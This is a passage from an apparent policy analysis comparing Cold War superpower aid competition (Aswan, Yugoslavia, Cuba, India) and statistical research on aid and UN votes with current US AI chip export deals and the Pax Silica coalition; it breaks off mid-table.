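The Soviet Union agreed to lend Egypt about $100 million for the dam in December 1958, twenty-nine months after Dulles's decision, and about $225 million more in 1960. The two loans came to only a quarter of the sum that had worried the State Department, so the United States had overestimated the Soviet offer. Nasser had also overestimated how long the United States would keep bidding.

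Egypt also received American wheat for bread while Soviet engineers were building the dam. President Johnson resumed food shipments in December 1965 after a break, and JTA's *President Johnson Authorizes Resumption of U.S. Food Shipments to Egypt* (1965) put the new agreement at about $55 million over six months. American officials attributed the decision to Egypt's more moderate foreign policy, including an agreement to end the war in Yemen.

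### Yugoslavia after the break with Stalin

The Cominform expelled Yugoslavia on 28 June 1948, after its leader, Josip Broz Tito, refused to take Stalin's orders. Western diplomats in Belgrade were astonished, because they had thought Tito was the Soviet Union's staunchest ally (Parrillo 2018, *The Anglo-American Special Relationship and Yugoslavia*). The Soviet bloc then cut off trade and credit. In September 1949, when Yugoslavia was short of food, the American Export-Import Bank lent it $20 million. *Assistance to Jugoslavs* reported that by August 1951 the United States, Britain and France had put together a joint package of $50 million. By 1957, American aid since the break had passed $1.5 billion, according to Time's *Yugoslavia*.

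Tito kept one-party communist rule and stayed out of NATO. Washington accepted this because its main aim was to keep Yugoslavia independent of Moscow, as the State Department's *Operations Coordinating Board Report* confirms. It also hoped that eastern Europeans would notice how well an independent communist country could live. Tito wanted independence anyway, so the United States was paying him to continue a policy he had already chosen, though he may well have been unable to afford it without the money.

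Khrushchev came to Belgrade in 1955 to make peace, and Soviet credits followed. When Tito recognised East Germany in 1957, the State Department announced that it was "reappraising" American aid, but it still delivered what it had already promised. The next year Moscow postponed its own credits for five years because it disliked the Yugoslav party's new programme. Each superpower could punish Tito a little, but neither dared to punish him so much that he would side with the other.

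### Cuba and the sugar quota

Before Fidel Castro took power in January 1959, Cuba sold more than half its sugar exports to the United States under a quota, usually at well above the world price. Castro's government redistributed land, including land belonging to American companies, and looked for other buyers. In February 1960 the Soviet Union agreed to buy about a million tons of sugar a year and to lend Cuba $100 million at 2.5 per cent interest, the same rate it charged India.

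That summer, American and British oil companies in Cuba, with Washington's encouragement, refused to refine Soviet crude, so Castro seized their refineries. On 6 July President Eisenhower cut 700,000 tons from the rest of Cuba's 1960 sugar quota. Within days Khrushchev promised to buy that sugar and hinted that Soviet rockets could defend the island. Castro nationalised more American property, and Eisenhower banned most exports to Cuba in October and set the next quota at zero. Communist countries agreed to take 4 million tons in 1961 at 4 cents a pound, more than the world price but less than Americans had paid.

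CIA-trained Cuban exiles landed at the Bay of Pigs in April 1961, and Castro's forces defeated them. In May 1962 Khrushchev decided to put nuclear missiles in Cuba, partly to deter another invasion and partly to make up for the Soviet Union's shortage of long-range missiles. When the United States discovered the missiles in October, the superpowers came closer to nuclear war than they had ever been.

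Cuba had replaced the United States with the Soviet Union as its dominant customer. Khrushchev did not consult Castro before agreeing with Kennedy to remove the missiles. Soviet oil deliveries fell short of Cuba's needs in 1967, Castro announced petrol rationing in January 1968, and in August he endorsed the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia. Historians disagree about how much the oil influenced him, but he no longer had an American offer to use against Soviet pressure.

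### What leverage required

India, Egypt and Yugoslavia got the most when four conditions held: both superpowers wanted something from them, they had a believable alternative, they could use what they received, and the donors did not coordinate. Contrary to the simple bidding model, a second donor did not automatically increase what donors offered for alignment.

The superpowers wanted India as a showcase for their economic systems, and India received about an eighth of all American foreign aid at the peak in the mid-1960s. Paul McGarr, one of the reviewers in Raghavan and colleagues, describes how American enthusiasm for India declined under Johnson and largely ended under Nixon, while Khrushchev's successors moved from building factories to selling arms. India was still as large and as poor as before, but it could no longer get as much from either side by staying non-aligned.

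A non-aligned state could bargain over a good only if the other side could also supply it. The Soviet Union could build a steelworks at Bokaro, so India could give up on winning support from the US Congress. But the Soviet Union could not replace American wheat, because it was buying grain abroad itself after poor harvests. The alternative supplier also had to be reliable. In 1962 India chose Soviet MiG-21 fighters partly to deter China. According to Manu Bhagavan's review, Khrushchev delayed the aircraft shortly before China attacked that October, and told China but not India. He restored the original schedule by the end of November, after the fighting had stopped.

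A state's expertise and industrial capacity affect how well it can bargain for aid. The Lok Sabha Estimates Committee found that a single official had negotiated the first Rourkela agreement without a legal, financial or technical adviser. Because India had underestimated how much steel it needed, it had to pay the German consultants about 7 million rupees more to redesign the plant for twice the output. It also paid consultants on the three steel plants about 100 million rupees, some $21 million, without doing enough to acquire their know-how. One plant built with Soviet help was supposed to deliver 29,000 tons of equipment but delivered only 500. By the time of Bokaro, Indian firms could make much of what a steelworks required, so India had to ask for less.

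Engerman thinks competing donors also weakened the Indian state, because rival ministries and officials each found a foreign patron for their own plans. Andreas Hilger, another reviewer in the roundtable, is less convinced. He points out that lines of authority in Delhi were unclear from the start and the same officials often used help from both sides.

The effect of coordination among donors is harder to judge. The Western countries that lent to India formed a consortium in 1958, which let Johnson use American wheat to make demands on all of them. But Amit Das Gupta argues in the same roundtable that the United States largely failed to dominate the consortium, and that West Germany alone gave India more than the whole Soviet bloc. Canada made grants when others were lending. Yugoslavia's Western donors also worked together, but Tito still did well because they all feared his collapse. Coordination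 hurts a recipient when donors use it to limit what they pay or to agree on conditions, but the recipient may get more when donors use it to share the cost.

Rival donors can also refuse the same request without agreeing to do so. Around 1960 India had a prototype of its own supersonic fighter but no suitable engine, and both Western countries and Moscow refused to supply one. According to Das Gupta, neither superpower wanted a new competitor in the aircraft market. Moscow instead sold India MiG-21s and licensed it to build more. A country that wants to design its own AI chips today may likewise find that both superpowers would rather supply it with theirs.

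The campaign for a New International Economic Order failed on nearly every condition. At their 1973 summit in Algiers, the non-aligned countries called for changes to the rules of world trade, and the UN General Assembly adopted a declaration along these lines in May 1974. The declaration called for better prices for raw materials, easier access to technology and more control over foreign companies. Oil exporters had just quadrupled their price, so raw materials seemed to be a source of power.

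A steel plant for India might keep India friendly, but a new rule on copper prices would benefit dozens of countries whatever they did afterwards, so Western governments could refuse it without losing any particular partner. The Soviet Union made no competing offer, arguing that the former colonial powers should pay for the damage they had done. The countries campaigning for new rules also had conflicting interests, since higher oil prices were a disaster for poor countries that had to import oil. Western governments coordinated more closely through new annual summits and an energy agency. UN officials proposed a $6 billion fund to steady commodity prices, but the fund that governments agreed to in 1980 had only about $750 million and did not come into force until 1989.

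Countries that hope to bargain collectively over AI at the United Nations can win the vote and still get little if no donor fears losing them to the other side.

### When donors took benefits away

Suez and Cuba suggest that withdrawing a benefit can be more dangerous than offering one. A threat to cut off aid restrains a government only while it still has aid to lose. Before 19 July 1956, Nasser would have lost the dam money if he had seized the canal. A week later that money was already gone, and he had a public insult to answer and a dam to pay for. Cutting the sugar quota likewise removed one of Castro's remaining reasons to spare American property, and gave Khrushchev an opportunity to step in.

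When Dulles withdrew the American offer to help fund the Aswan dam, Egypt nationalised the Suez Canal company, whose shareholders were mainly British and French. If a donor cuts off a country's access to AI, that country may likewise retaliate against an easier target, such as the mines or data centres of one of the donor's allies.

Neither crisis had a single cause, however. France was already angry at Nasser for supporting the rebels in Algeria, and Israel feared his new weapons. In March 1960, almost four months before he cut Cuba's sugar quota, Eisenhower had approved the CIA's plan to train Cuban exiles. Khrushchev decided to send the missiles nearly two years after that cut, and the Bay of Pigs probably influenced him more than sugar did.

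Suez and Cuba were also chosen because they ended badly, so they can't be used to estimate how often withdrawals do. Suppose that donors withdrew benefits 100 times during the Cold War and offered them 1,000 times, and that crises followed two of the withdrawals and 20 of the offers. The risk would be 2 per cent in both cases, but someone who looked only at Suez and Cuba couldn't know that. Offers can be dangerous too. The Marshall Plan deepened the division of Europe, and the 1955 Soviet arms deal with Egypt helped persuade Israel to attack Egypt.

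Donors often withdrew or delayed aid without causing a crisis, as when Johnson held back India's wheat and Moscow postponed Yugoslavia's credits. India withdrew its request for American funding of the Bokaro steel plant before Congress could reject it, thanked Kennedy for trying, and continued to receive more American aid than any other country. Nasser, by contrast, learned of Dulles's decision on the Aswan Dam from a public statement that cast doubt on Egypt's economy.

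## Statistical studies of aid, votes and donor competition

Statistical studies compare dozens of countries, and sometimes more than a hundred, over many years, so they also cover aid that ended less dramatically than it did at Suez or in Cuba. Most examine whether governments that receive more aid from a superpower vote with it more often at the United Nations. UN votes are a convenient measure of alignment because the UN publishes them and nearly every country casts them.

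### Donors give to their friends

Aid can correlate with votes without changing them, because donors may give more to governments that already agree with them. Suppose five friendly governments receive $100 million each and vote with the United States on 60 per cent of resolutions, while five critical governments receive $20 million each and vote with it on 30 per cent. Aid and votes correlate perfectly, but if all ten would vote the same way without the money, the United States has bought no votes. This selection problem can also hide a real effect. A donor that spends heavily on wavering governments may seem to get little for its money, even though those governments would have stopped voting with it without the aid.

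In *Who Gives Foreign Aid to Whom and Why?*, Alesina and Dollar (2000) studied aid from the main Western donors between 1970 and 1994. They found that politics and strategy shaped its direction as much as the recipients' poverty and policies did. Former colonies and countries that voted with the donor at the UN received more aid. These results explain where the aid went, but they can't show how the recipients would have voted without it.

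Comparing each country with itself in other years is a partial remedy, because it removes the effect of lasting differences between countries, such as a colonial past or a useful harbour. But a country's relations with a donor also change over time. A coup may install a pro-American government that starts voting with the United States and gets more aid, without either change causing the other. Researchers therefore look for changes in aid, or in a donor's reasons for giving it, that are unrelated to the recipient's own politics.

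### The price of a Security Council seat

The UN Security Council can authorise sanctions and war. It has five permanent members and ten others that hold seats for two years and can't run again immediately. A resolution needs nine votes, so a government that matters little to Washington in most years can suddenly matter a lot while it holds a seat. Kuziemko and Werker (2006), in *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?*, used American records from 1946 to 2001 to study how aid to developing countries changed when they joined the council.

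| Comparison | Extra American aid for Council members |
|---|---|
| Members compared with all other developing countries | About 360% |
| The same country on and off the Council | 59% |
| The same country, in years when the Council was least in the news | None |
| The same country, in years of moderate news coverage | About 54%, which could be chance |
| The same country, in years when the Council was most in the news | Nearly 170% |

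The drop from 360 to 59 per cent shows how large the selection problem is. Regional powers such as Brazil win seats more often than countries such as Laos, and most of the larger figure reflects such differences between countries.

Kuziemko and Werker measured how busy the Council was by counting *New York Times* articles that mentioned it. Governments campaign for seats years ahead and can't know what the Council will be debating when they arrive. Cameroon and Angola, for example, could not have known that their terms would coincide with the American push for war in Iraq. Members' aid did not rise in quiet years, as it should have if some governments were simply getting better at both winning seats and attracting aid. The estimate for the busiest years is rough, since it falls to about 110 per cent in a smaller sample after controlling for each country's income.

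The timing also suggests that the aid was payment for votes. Aid was no higher than usual in the year before a country's election to the Council. It rose in the year of the election, peaked in the second year of the term at about double its normal level, and then fell back. If membership had merely drawn attention to a country's poverty, some of the extra aid should have lasted.

The sums were small by the standards of AI spending. Global Policy Forum, a group that followed the UN's work, quoted the researchers' estimate that a typical developing country on the Council could expect an extra $16 million from the United States. The United States appears to have paid for temporary support when it needed it, and there is no sign that it tried to build a lasting relationship.

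Kuziemko and Werker measured how much aid the United States gave Security Council members, but did not examine how those members voted. In their 2014 book on money and the Security Council, James Vreeland and Axel Dreher argue that the extra aid went only to members that voted with the United States. Washington has also punished opposition, as when Yemen lost American aid after refusing to vote for the use of force against Iraq.

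The United States can also pay through organisations that it influences. A Council seat brought an 8 per cent rise in UN aid, mainly through UNICEF, the children's agency, where American influence is strong. Foncillas, Kersting and Kilby (2025), in *Dirty Work and the Domestic Politics of Aid*, examine when Washington prefers the World Bank to its own aid budget. Earlier explanations were that presidents use the Bank for governments that American voters dislike, because responsibility for a Bank loan is harder to trace, or that they use it when the opposing party controls Congress. Foncillas and colleagues argue that the two conditions work together. A tally of direct American aid would therefore miss some payments, especially those to unpopular partners.

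### Which kinds of aid move votes

All UN members vote in the General Assembly, but most of its resolutions are not binding, so votes there should take less aid to win than votes on binding ones. In *Does US Aid Buy UN General Assembly Votes?*, Dreher, Nunnenkamp and Thiele (2006) name ten earlier studies, of which six found that aid was associated with votes and four found that it had no effect. They suspected that researchers had erred by adding all types of aid together, because a government has more reason to vote with a donor in return for money it can spend as it likes than for a clinic the donor has designed.

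The researchers followed 143 countries from 1973 to 2002. To deal with selection, they predicted American aid from the aid given by Denmark, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden, which earlier research had found did not depend on UN votes. If these four countries and the United States all give more to Ghana in the same year, the most likely reason is that Ghana's needs have grown. The researchers then tested whether UN votes varied with the predicted part of American aid.

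Programme aid, which isn't tied to a particular project, did move votes. The effect came mainly from general budget support, which is paid straight into a government's budget. Untied grants, which the recipient need not spend on American goods, also moved votes, but project aid and loans did not. On votes that the State Department had classed as important, the estimated effects of budget support and untied grants were more than twice as large. There was no comparable pattern for the other six members of the G7 group of rich democracies.

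The effect on votes was modest. In the version published in 2008, 1 per cent more programme aid raised a country's agreement with the United States by 0.03 per cent. If that ratio held for large changes, doubling the aid would raise a country's agreement from 30 per cent of votes to about 31 per cent.

Correcting for selection more than tripled the estimated effect of programme aid. This is odd, because if Washington were mainly rewarding its friends, the correction should have made the estimate smaller. Perhaps the United States was giving more to countries that were drifting away from it, which would hide part of the effect in a simple comparison. But the four countries' aid was also a fairly weak predictor of American aid, and weak predictors can produce misleading estimates, so the direction of the effect is more believable than its size.

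How researchers count abstentions also matters. Dreher, Nunnenkamp and Thiele count a vote as agreement only if both countries do the same thing. If the United States votes no and pays another government to abstain instead of voting yes, their measure misses what the United States has gained.

Wang studied how 65 countries voted on issues important to the United States between 1984 and 1993. Increases in American aid were associated with more support, but the level of aid was not. One possible explanation is that governments come to treat an established payment as their due. If so, a donor that renews the same allowance of cloud access every year might earn less gratitude each time, although the recipient would still suffer from losing it.

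The evidence on Soviet aid during the Cold War is mixed. Lundborg tested the gift-exchange model against data and found that both superpowers used aid to attract support and that recipients offered support to attract aid. But Wittkopf, who compared Western and Soviet-bloc donors in 1962 and 1967, found that only American aid was correlated with votes. India and Egypt each took money from both sides, so their votes were unlikely to reveal much about either donor.

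### Chinese finance and loyalty to Beijing

China does not publish full accounts of its aid, so researchers assemble records of individual projects from news reports and other sources. In *Apples and Dragon Fruits*, Dreher, Fuchs and colleagues (2018) used such data on more than 2,000 projects in Africa from 2000 onwards. They separated finance on generous terms, such as grants, from ordinary loans and export credits, and found that politics mainly shaped the generous finance, while the commercial finance was related to trade and oil. A country that voted with China in the UN General Assembly 10 percentage points more often received about 51 per cent more in grants.

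China also seems to have taken Security Council membership into account. African governments received far less generous finance from China while they held a seat, which the researchers interpret as punishment for helping the West. Few African countries sit on the Council at once, so this result depends on a small number of cases. Many project records also omit the project's value, so the amounts are uncertain.

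*Banking on Beijing*, a 2022 book by the same team, extends the analysis to most of the developing world and reaches a similar conclusion about the split between political aid and commercial lending. Landry (2018), in *Comparing the Determinants of Western and Chinese Development Finance Flows to Africa*, found that UN voting influenced Chinese finance more than Western finance. In the Pacific islands, however, China did not give more aid to countries that voted with it between 2000 and 2014. Landry also found that China sent more money to badly governed countries than the West did. Dreher, Fuchs and colleagues saw no sign that corrupt or authoritarian governments received more Chinese finance, though corrupt countries did get more projects.

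These studies show which countries receive Chinese money, but not whether it changes their votes. Many developing countries voted with China long before it had much to lend, often because they and China both resented Western criticism of their human rights records. Beijing may be rewarding countries that already supported it, much as Western donors do.

Taiwan provides a tougher test of what China can obtain, because Beijing won't have full diplomatic relations with a government that also has them with Taipei. Burkina Faso, the Gambia, São Tomé and Príncipe, and Swaziland recognised Taiwan and received no official Chinese finance between 2000 and 2011. Chad received none from 2000 until it switched to Beijing in August 2006, after which Chinese money began to arrive. China sometimes pays in advance, as it did for a bridge in Senegal in 2004, the year before Senegal switched.

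Three of the four holdouts have since recognised Beijing. Clear terms and a visible reward may have helped, but China also became a much larger market over those years, and each switch made the remaining governments look more isolated.

### Whether aid wins over the public

A donor that wants lasting alignment might hope to win over the population, because a government that changes sides can change back. In *Foreign Aid and Soft Power*, Blair, Marty and Roessler (2021) combined opinion surveys with the locations of aid projects to test whether American and Chinese aid does this in 38 African countries.

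Donors don't choose sites at random, so the researchers also looked at places where a project was planned but not yet started. Suppose 60 per cent of people who live far from any project like China, compared with 52 per cent near sites where building has not begun and 50 per cent near finished Chinese projects. The projects would then account for only 2 points of the 10-point gap between the first group and the last, because the other 8 points were there before building began.

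Chinese aid did not make people near the projects more favourable to China, and may have made them less so. American aid appears to have increased support for the United States and for liberal democratic values such as the importance of elections. Chinese aid did not weaken those values, but it increased support for Britain, France and other former colonial powers, perhaps because people compared one foreign power with another.

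The comparison is valid only if people near finished and future sites would otherwise have held similar opinions. It also measures local effects, so it would miss the effect of a president's televised speech about a new Chinese railway if people across the country reacted in the same way. American aid may have done better partly because it paid for medical treatment that kept people's relatives alive, which is easier to credit to a donor than a stretch of road. Goldsmith, Horiuchi and Wood found in 2014 that American spending on HIV and AIDS considerably improved views of the United States in the countries that received it.

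This makes it risky for the AI coalitions to assume that a data centre will be popular with its neighbours, who may notice its use of water and power more than its benefits. A medical or teaching service that people use themselves is more likely to be popular. But even a popular donor needs the government to act on public opinion, and an autocrat can ignore it.

### Whether a rival donor weakens conditions

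Recipients care more about whether a second donor lets them refuse the first one's demands. In *Conditioning the Effects of Aid* (2004), Thad Dunning studied Western aid and democracy in sub-Saharan Africa from 1975 to 1997. Aid was associated with a small improvement in democracy, but only from 1987 onwards, when Soviet competition was fading. Dunning argues that Western governments could not credibly threaten to cut off an undemocratic client until it could no longer turn to Moscow. In November 1991 donors suspended new aid to Kenya, and within weeks President Daniel arap Moi agreed to legalise opposition parties.

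Dunning's result fits the theory that donor competition weakens aid conditions, but comparing two periods can't separate the loss of the Soviet alternative from everything else that changed around the end of the Cold War. Communist one-party states had collapsed in eastern Europe, African economies were in deep trouble, and Kenyans had been demonstrating for reform before the donors acted.

After China became a lender, it lent much more to some countries than to others, which allows a finer comparison. Hernandez (2017), in *Are “New” Donors Challenging World Bank Conditionality?*, studied 54 African countries from 1980 to 2013. The World Bank, in which the United States is the largest shareholder, attaches policy conditions to many of its loans. World Bank loans to countries that received Chinese aid had about 15 per cent fewer conditions for each percentage-point increase in that aid, so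 a loan that would otherwise have had 20 conditions would have 17 after a one-point increase.

Maroof (2020) explains in *Assessing the Impact of China's Aid on the World Bank Conditionality* that Hernandez considered whether the Bank might demand more reforms from countries whose Chinese loans were pushing them too deeply into debt. The fall in conditions suggests that the Bank's wish to keep borrowers was stronger than any such concern about debt. Aid from Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates was also linked to lighter terms for better-off borrowers, but only until about 2000.

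Researchers disagree about how much of this China caused. *The Evolution of World Bank Conditionality* (2020) finds that the subjects of the Bank's conditions depend heavily on the year of the loan and very little on the borrower. The Bank was dropping widely criticized conditions at about the time Chinese lending took off, so anyone who looked only at the overall trend could mistake the change for a response to China. Clarke and Dolan examined the Bank's more recent loans and found that Chinese aid had no effect on how demanding the Bank's conditions were.

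McLean, in *Negotiating over Transparency*, tries to resolve the dispute by asking which borrowers could credibly threaten to turn to China and which conditions they most wanted to avoid. Pakistan voted much as China did at the UN and received 280 Chinese-funded projects, so the World Bank had reason to take such a threat seriously. Argentina, by contrast, received its first Chinese-funded project only in 2007. McLean compared World Bank loans from 2004 to 2017 and found that countries closer to China accepted fewer conditions, especially on matters such as open budgets and independent courts, which can threaten an authoritarian leader in a way that a promise on energy efficiency does not.

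In public administration, for example, a borrower whose UN voting was one standard deviation further from China's, a fairly typical gap, had about 1.1 more conditions. Loans with any such conditions averaged 2.1. The link between Chinese projects and the total number of conditions was much weaker.

McLean's evidence has a selection problem, because governments that dislike scrutiny may both vote with China and bargain harder against transparency. Countries close to the United States also received fewer conditions. Washington can use its influence in the Bank to help its friends, so loyalty may earn a borrower easy terms, as may having another lender to turn to. Similarly, an American ally may get generous terms for AI chips without having used talks with Beijing as leverage.

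Haley Swedlund's *Is China Eroding the Bargaining Power of Traditional Donors in Africa?* (2017) reaches a more sceptical conclusion. Swedlund surveyed aid officials from Western governments and international agencies in twenty African countries and interviewed others. They gave little indication that China had seriously weakened their position. Officials may be slow to notice, or reluctant to admit, that governments have stopped listening to them, but they see parts of the bargaining that a list of loan conditions doesn't show. If a government was already ignoring half of the Bank's conditions, the Bank loses little influence by removing a few of them.

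Chinese and Western aid also often pay for different things. A health ministry that depends on American money for medicines can't replace it with a Chinese loan for a port. Hernandez and Swedlund could therefore both be right, because competition may remove some unwelcome conditions without giving recipients much power over the relationship as a whole. Similarly, a Soviet steelworks didn't help India bargain over American wheat.

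Competition may also increase the amount on offer. Caiazzo and colleagues find that American aid rises where Chinese financing rises, which seems to support this, though both donors could be reacting to the same oil discovery or election. The closure of USAID in 2025 allows a new test because it cut aid to friendly and critical governments alike. If American aid had been buying votes, support for the United States should fall most in the countries that lost the most budget money. If competition was keeping conditions light, Chinese lenders should now be able to ask for more.

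### From aid to chips and models

A government gives up almost nothing by casting a vote in the General Assembly, and it can vote differently next year. Giving up a rival's technology is much more expensive. American regulators estimated that replacing Chinese equipment in the networks of small American telephone and internet companies would cost about $5 billion, roughly 300 times the $16 million that a typical Council member could expect. Evidence that modest sums can buy a few votes is therefore almost no evidence that similar sums could get a country to remove Chinese models from its ministries or leave WAICO. China's success over Taiwan is a somewhat closer comparison because China won exclusive recognition, but closing an embassy is easier than rebuilding a tax system on different technology.

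AI transfers also resemble the forms of aid that did not change votes. A government can spend budget support on salaries, roads or a campaign promise, but it can't pay salaries with chips. Dreher, Nunnenkamp and Thiele cite an estimate that aid loses 13 to 23 per cent of its value when the recipient has to spend it on the donor's goods. On that estimate, $100 million of credit with an American cloud company would be worth $77 million to $87 million to the recipient, and probably less if the recipient had no engineers to use it.

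How much this matters depends on the recipient's own plans. If the United Arab Emirates was going to spend $1 billion on American computing power anyway, receiving $100 million worth as a gift frees $100 million for something else, so the gift is almost as good as cash. A poor country with no AI budget has no spending to redirect. Where advanced chips are scarce, permission to buy them can be worth more than a discount, because a country without a licence can't legally get them at any price. The aid studies cover nothing quite like this permission, although a loan from a lender of last resort comes close.

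The findings on conditions probably apply to AI more directly, provided the rival's product is a real substitute. Chinese and World Bank loans both provide money, but an open-weight Chinese model can replace only some uses of an American frontier model and cannot replace the chips needed to run it. Recipients should have most success against the conditions that hurt them most, as the borrowers in McLean's study did. A government might accept American inspections of a data centre but fight hard against a ban on Chinese suppliers. Washington may care most about that ban, whereas the World Bank had less at stake in any one condition on open budgets.

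Nobody can yet run a study of this kind on Pax Silica or WAICO, because both are about a year old or younger and chose their first members partly for their existing sympathies. The best opportunity would be an accident, such as a factory fire, that delayed chips for some partners but not others, much as Italy's budget cut separated otherwise similar firms. Researchers could then compare the two groups' choice of suppliers and their export controls, which would reveal more than counting their votes again.

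## What the United States offers in AI, and on what terms

The most valuable thing the United States can offer another country in AI is permission to buy American chips. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the chips used to train advanced models, and buyers in much of the world, including the Gulf and Central Asia, need a US export licence for the best of them. In early 2025 the US government planned to ration these chips by a published formula. It now negotiates with one country at a time, and since December 2025 it has been bringing its preferred partners into a group called Pax Silica.

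### A published price, January to May 2025

A week before it left office, the Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, a rule that sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies, such as Britain, Japan and the Netherlands, could buy advanced chips almost without limit. China, Russia and other countries under an American arms embargo could buy almost none. Each of the remaining 120 or so countries faced a ceiling of 790 million units of processing power through 2027. An Nvidia H100, a standard chip for training models at the time, counted as about 15,800 units, so the ceiling was equivalent to roughly 50,000 H100s.

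A government in the middle tier could double its ceiling, gaining about 50,000 chips, by signing an agreement that brought its export controls and technology security into line with American ones. These terms were public, unlike the disguised bribes that Morgenthau complained left both sides unsure of the price. American cloud companies that met security standards could build beyond the ceilings, but they had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States and put no more than 7 per cent in any one middle-tier country.

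Donald Trump's Commerce Department dropped the rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies would have had to comply. Officials said it would burden American firms and damage relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-class status. They had a point about status, since Poland, a NATO member that hosts American troops, was in the same tier as Kazakhstan. But the repeal also removed the published terms for buying chips. A government that wants them now has to negotiate, and it may not know what terms its neighbour got. This favours rich buyers with something to offer over small countries that have little to offer beyond some spare electricity.

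On the same day, the department warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips anywhere in the world could breach American export law, because the company had probably relied on American technology to make them. The department soon softened the wording, but a government considering a threat to buy Chinese hardware still had to consider a new legal risk.

### The Gulf deals

Trump was touring the Gulf that week, and in Abu Dhabi he and the Emirati president unveiled plans for a data-centre campus that would eventually draw 5 gigawatts of power. Under preliminary terms that Reuters reported, the United Arab Emirates could import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, ten times what the repealed rule's basic ceiling would have allowed in total through 2027. About a fifth would go to G42, an Emirati AI company, and the rest to American companies operating there. In return, the UAE promised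 to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those at home, and to tighten its safeguards against chips leaking to other countries.

Unlike Marshall aid, this deal brings money into the United States. The UAE pays for the chips and also invests in America, while the United States transfers only the licence. American companies would run most of the chips and could suspend a customer in Abu Dhabi as quickly as one in Ohio, so Washington would keep more control than it usually has over hardware abroad.

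G42 itself had made the main concession on Chinese equipment earlier. American officials had worried for years about the company's links with Huawei. In December 2023 its chief executive said it was phasing out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both sides, and within a few months its investment arm had sold its holdings in Chinese companies. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024, under a security agreement that both governments supported. The chips took until November 2025, when the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips, on security and reporting conditions that it did not publish in full. At $30,000 to $40,000 a chip, buying the full amount would cost each company more than $1 billion.

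This sequence is the best evidence so far that offering access to American AI can persuade a foreign company to change suppliers. G42 gave up real business in China while it was seeking American technology. But this was a fairly easy concession, because a company about to fill its data centres with Nvidia chips has little further use for Huawei's. In 2021 the UAE rejected a harder demand from Washington, to remove Huawei from its telephone networks. The Huawei equipment stayed, and talks over American F-35 fighter jets stalled partly because of the dispute.

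### Complete packages

In July 2025 Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up the American AI Exports Program, which promotes the export of complete AI systems. A group of companies proposes a package that ranges from chips and servers to models, security and applications, and names the countries where it wants to sell. If officials approve, the group can seek federal loans, loan guarantees or insurance against political risk. A health ministry, for instance, might get a diagnostic service, the model behind it and the computing power to run it, all from American suppliers and partly financed with American credit.

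The administration's AI Action Plan, published the same week, argued that countries that cannot get American AI will turn to America's rivals, and that letting this happen would be an "unforced error". A package should also be harder to replace than any one of its parts. A ministry can swap one model for another in a few months if it controls the servers and the software around it. If the model, servers and software all came from the same group of suppliers, switching is much harder and more expensive, and the donor has much more leverage when the contract comes up for renewal.

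The programme wins a country's alignment only if it changes what that country would otherwise have done. *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Winter-Levy and Tawil, 2026) argues that the administration should treat the programme as economic statecraft, and warns against using it to approve deals that companies would pursue anyway. If an American cloud company already plans to build a data centre in Poland, a federal guarantee moves some of the company's risk to the taxpayer, but Poland gets the same data centre and owes Washington nothing new. The money would achieve more in a country that American firms consider too small or too risky, but companies are unlikely to put such countries at the top of their proposals.

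### The growth of Pax Silica

Seven governments signed the Pax Silica declaration in December 2025: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. In the same week, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200, a chip one generation behind its best, to approved Chinese customers, and that the American government would take a quarter of the proceeds. So from the start, Washington was asking its partners to rely less on China while reopening some of its own trade with China in the same technology.

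Qatar, the UAE and India joined in early 2026. The largest jump came at a Washington summit in June, when ten more members signed within a week, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). The most recent count is from ITIF, which listed 25 signatories in August. Totals vary slightly depending on how sources count the European Union and Taiwan. *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean's essay for the think tank ORF America, lists both in addition to 24 countries.

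At the June summit, 35 countries also signed the AI Opportunity Statement, which, MLex reports, commits them to policies that favour growth over strict regulation of AI. Jacob Helberg, who leads Pax Silica, said that governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction", according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). Signing the statement required little policy change from most of these countries, because few of them had strict AI laws.

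On November 15, a smaller group of ten governments went further, signing a declaration at a retreat in San Francisco on protecting the technology and infrastructure behind AI. Maxwell (2026) explains in *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest* that the declaration covers sensitive technologies, including the know-how to make them, and critical infrastructure such as ports, power supplies and communications. The signatories also promised to coordinate against economic coercion and reduce their reliance on vulnerable suppliers. They plan five working groups, on innovation policy, the use of AI in major industries, supply chains, secure industrial hubs, and the security and resilience of technology.

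The ten were the seven founders plus Qatar, the UAE and India. Maxwell reported that Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden were expected to follow within days. The Netherlands' signature would matter most, because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. But the declaration brings no immediate trade restrictions (Radar Digital, *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security*, 2026), so a government could sign it without stopping any sales to China. If the working groups agree on common export controls, the declaration will be much more useful to Washington.

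### What Washington has paid

In March 2026 the State Department announced plans to put $250 million of foreign assistance into a Pax Silica fund for minerals, manufacturing and chip supply chains, which required Congress's help. *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains as Questions Remain* (2026), an article in Bureaucracy Times, a small publication that works from official records, could not establish how much of the money Congress had approved or the department had spent.

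The most concrete project is a cargo-checking system that will begin in Panama. Companies that ship AI equipment through the country would register their goods in advance. Software would compare manifests with customs declarations and attach a cryptographic record to each shipment, so that officials could let trusted cargo through and inspect the rest. *Pax Silica Artificial Intelligence Assistance Project* (2026), the official notice from the Bureau of Economic and Business Affairs, invited bids until 20 August for up to three awards of $1 million to $50 million each, but left the total funding blank. The department told applicants that it would commit up to $50 million in total, including any expansion beyond Panama. Bean gives the figure as $50 billion, presumably by mistake. By 17 November, Bureaucracy Times had found no confirmed winner.

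According to the notice, the $50 million for Panama comes from the $250 million Pax Silica fund, so the two should not be added together. The table compares the full fund with Marshall aid, which totaled about $13 billion over four years, or $3.25 billion a year.

| Spending | Amount in a year | US output in that year | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marshall aid, average for 1948 to 1951 | $3.25 billion | About $300 billion | 1.1% |
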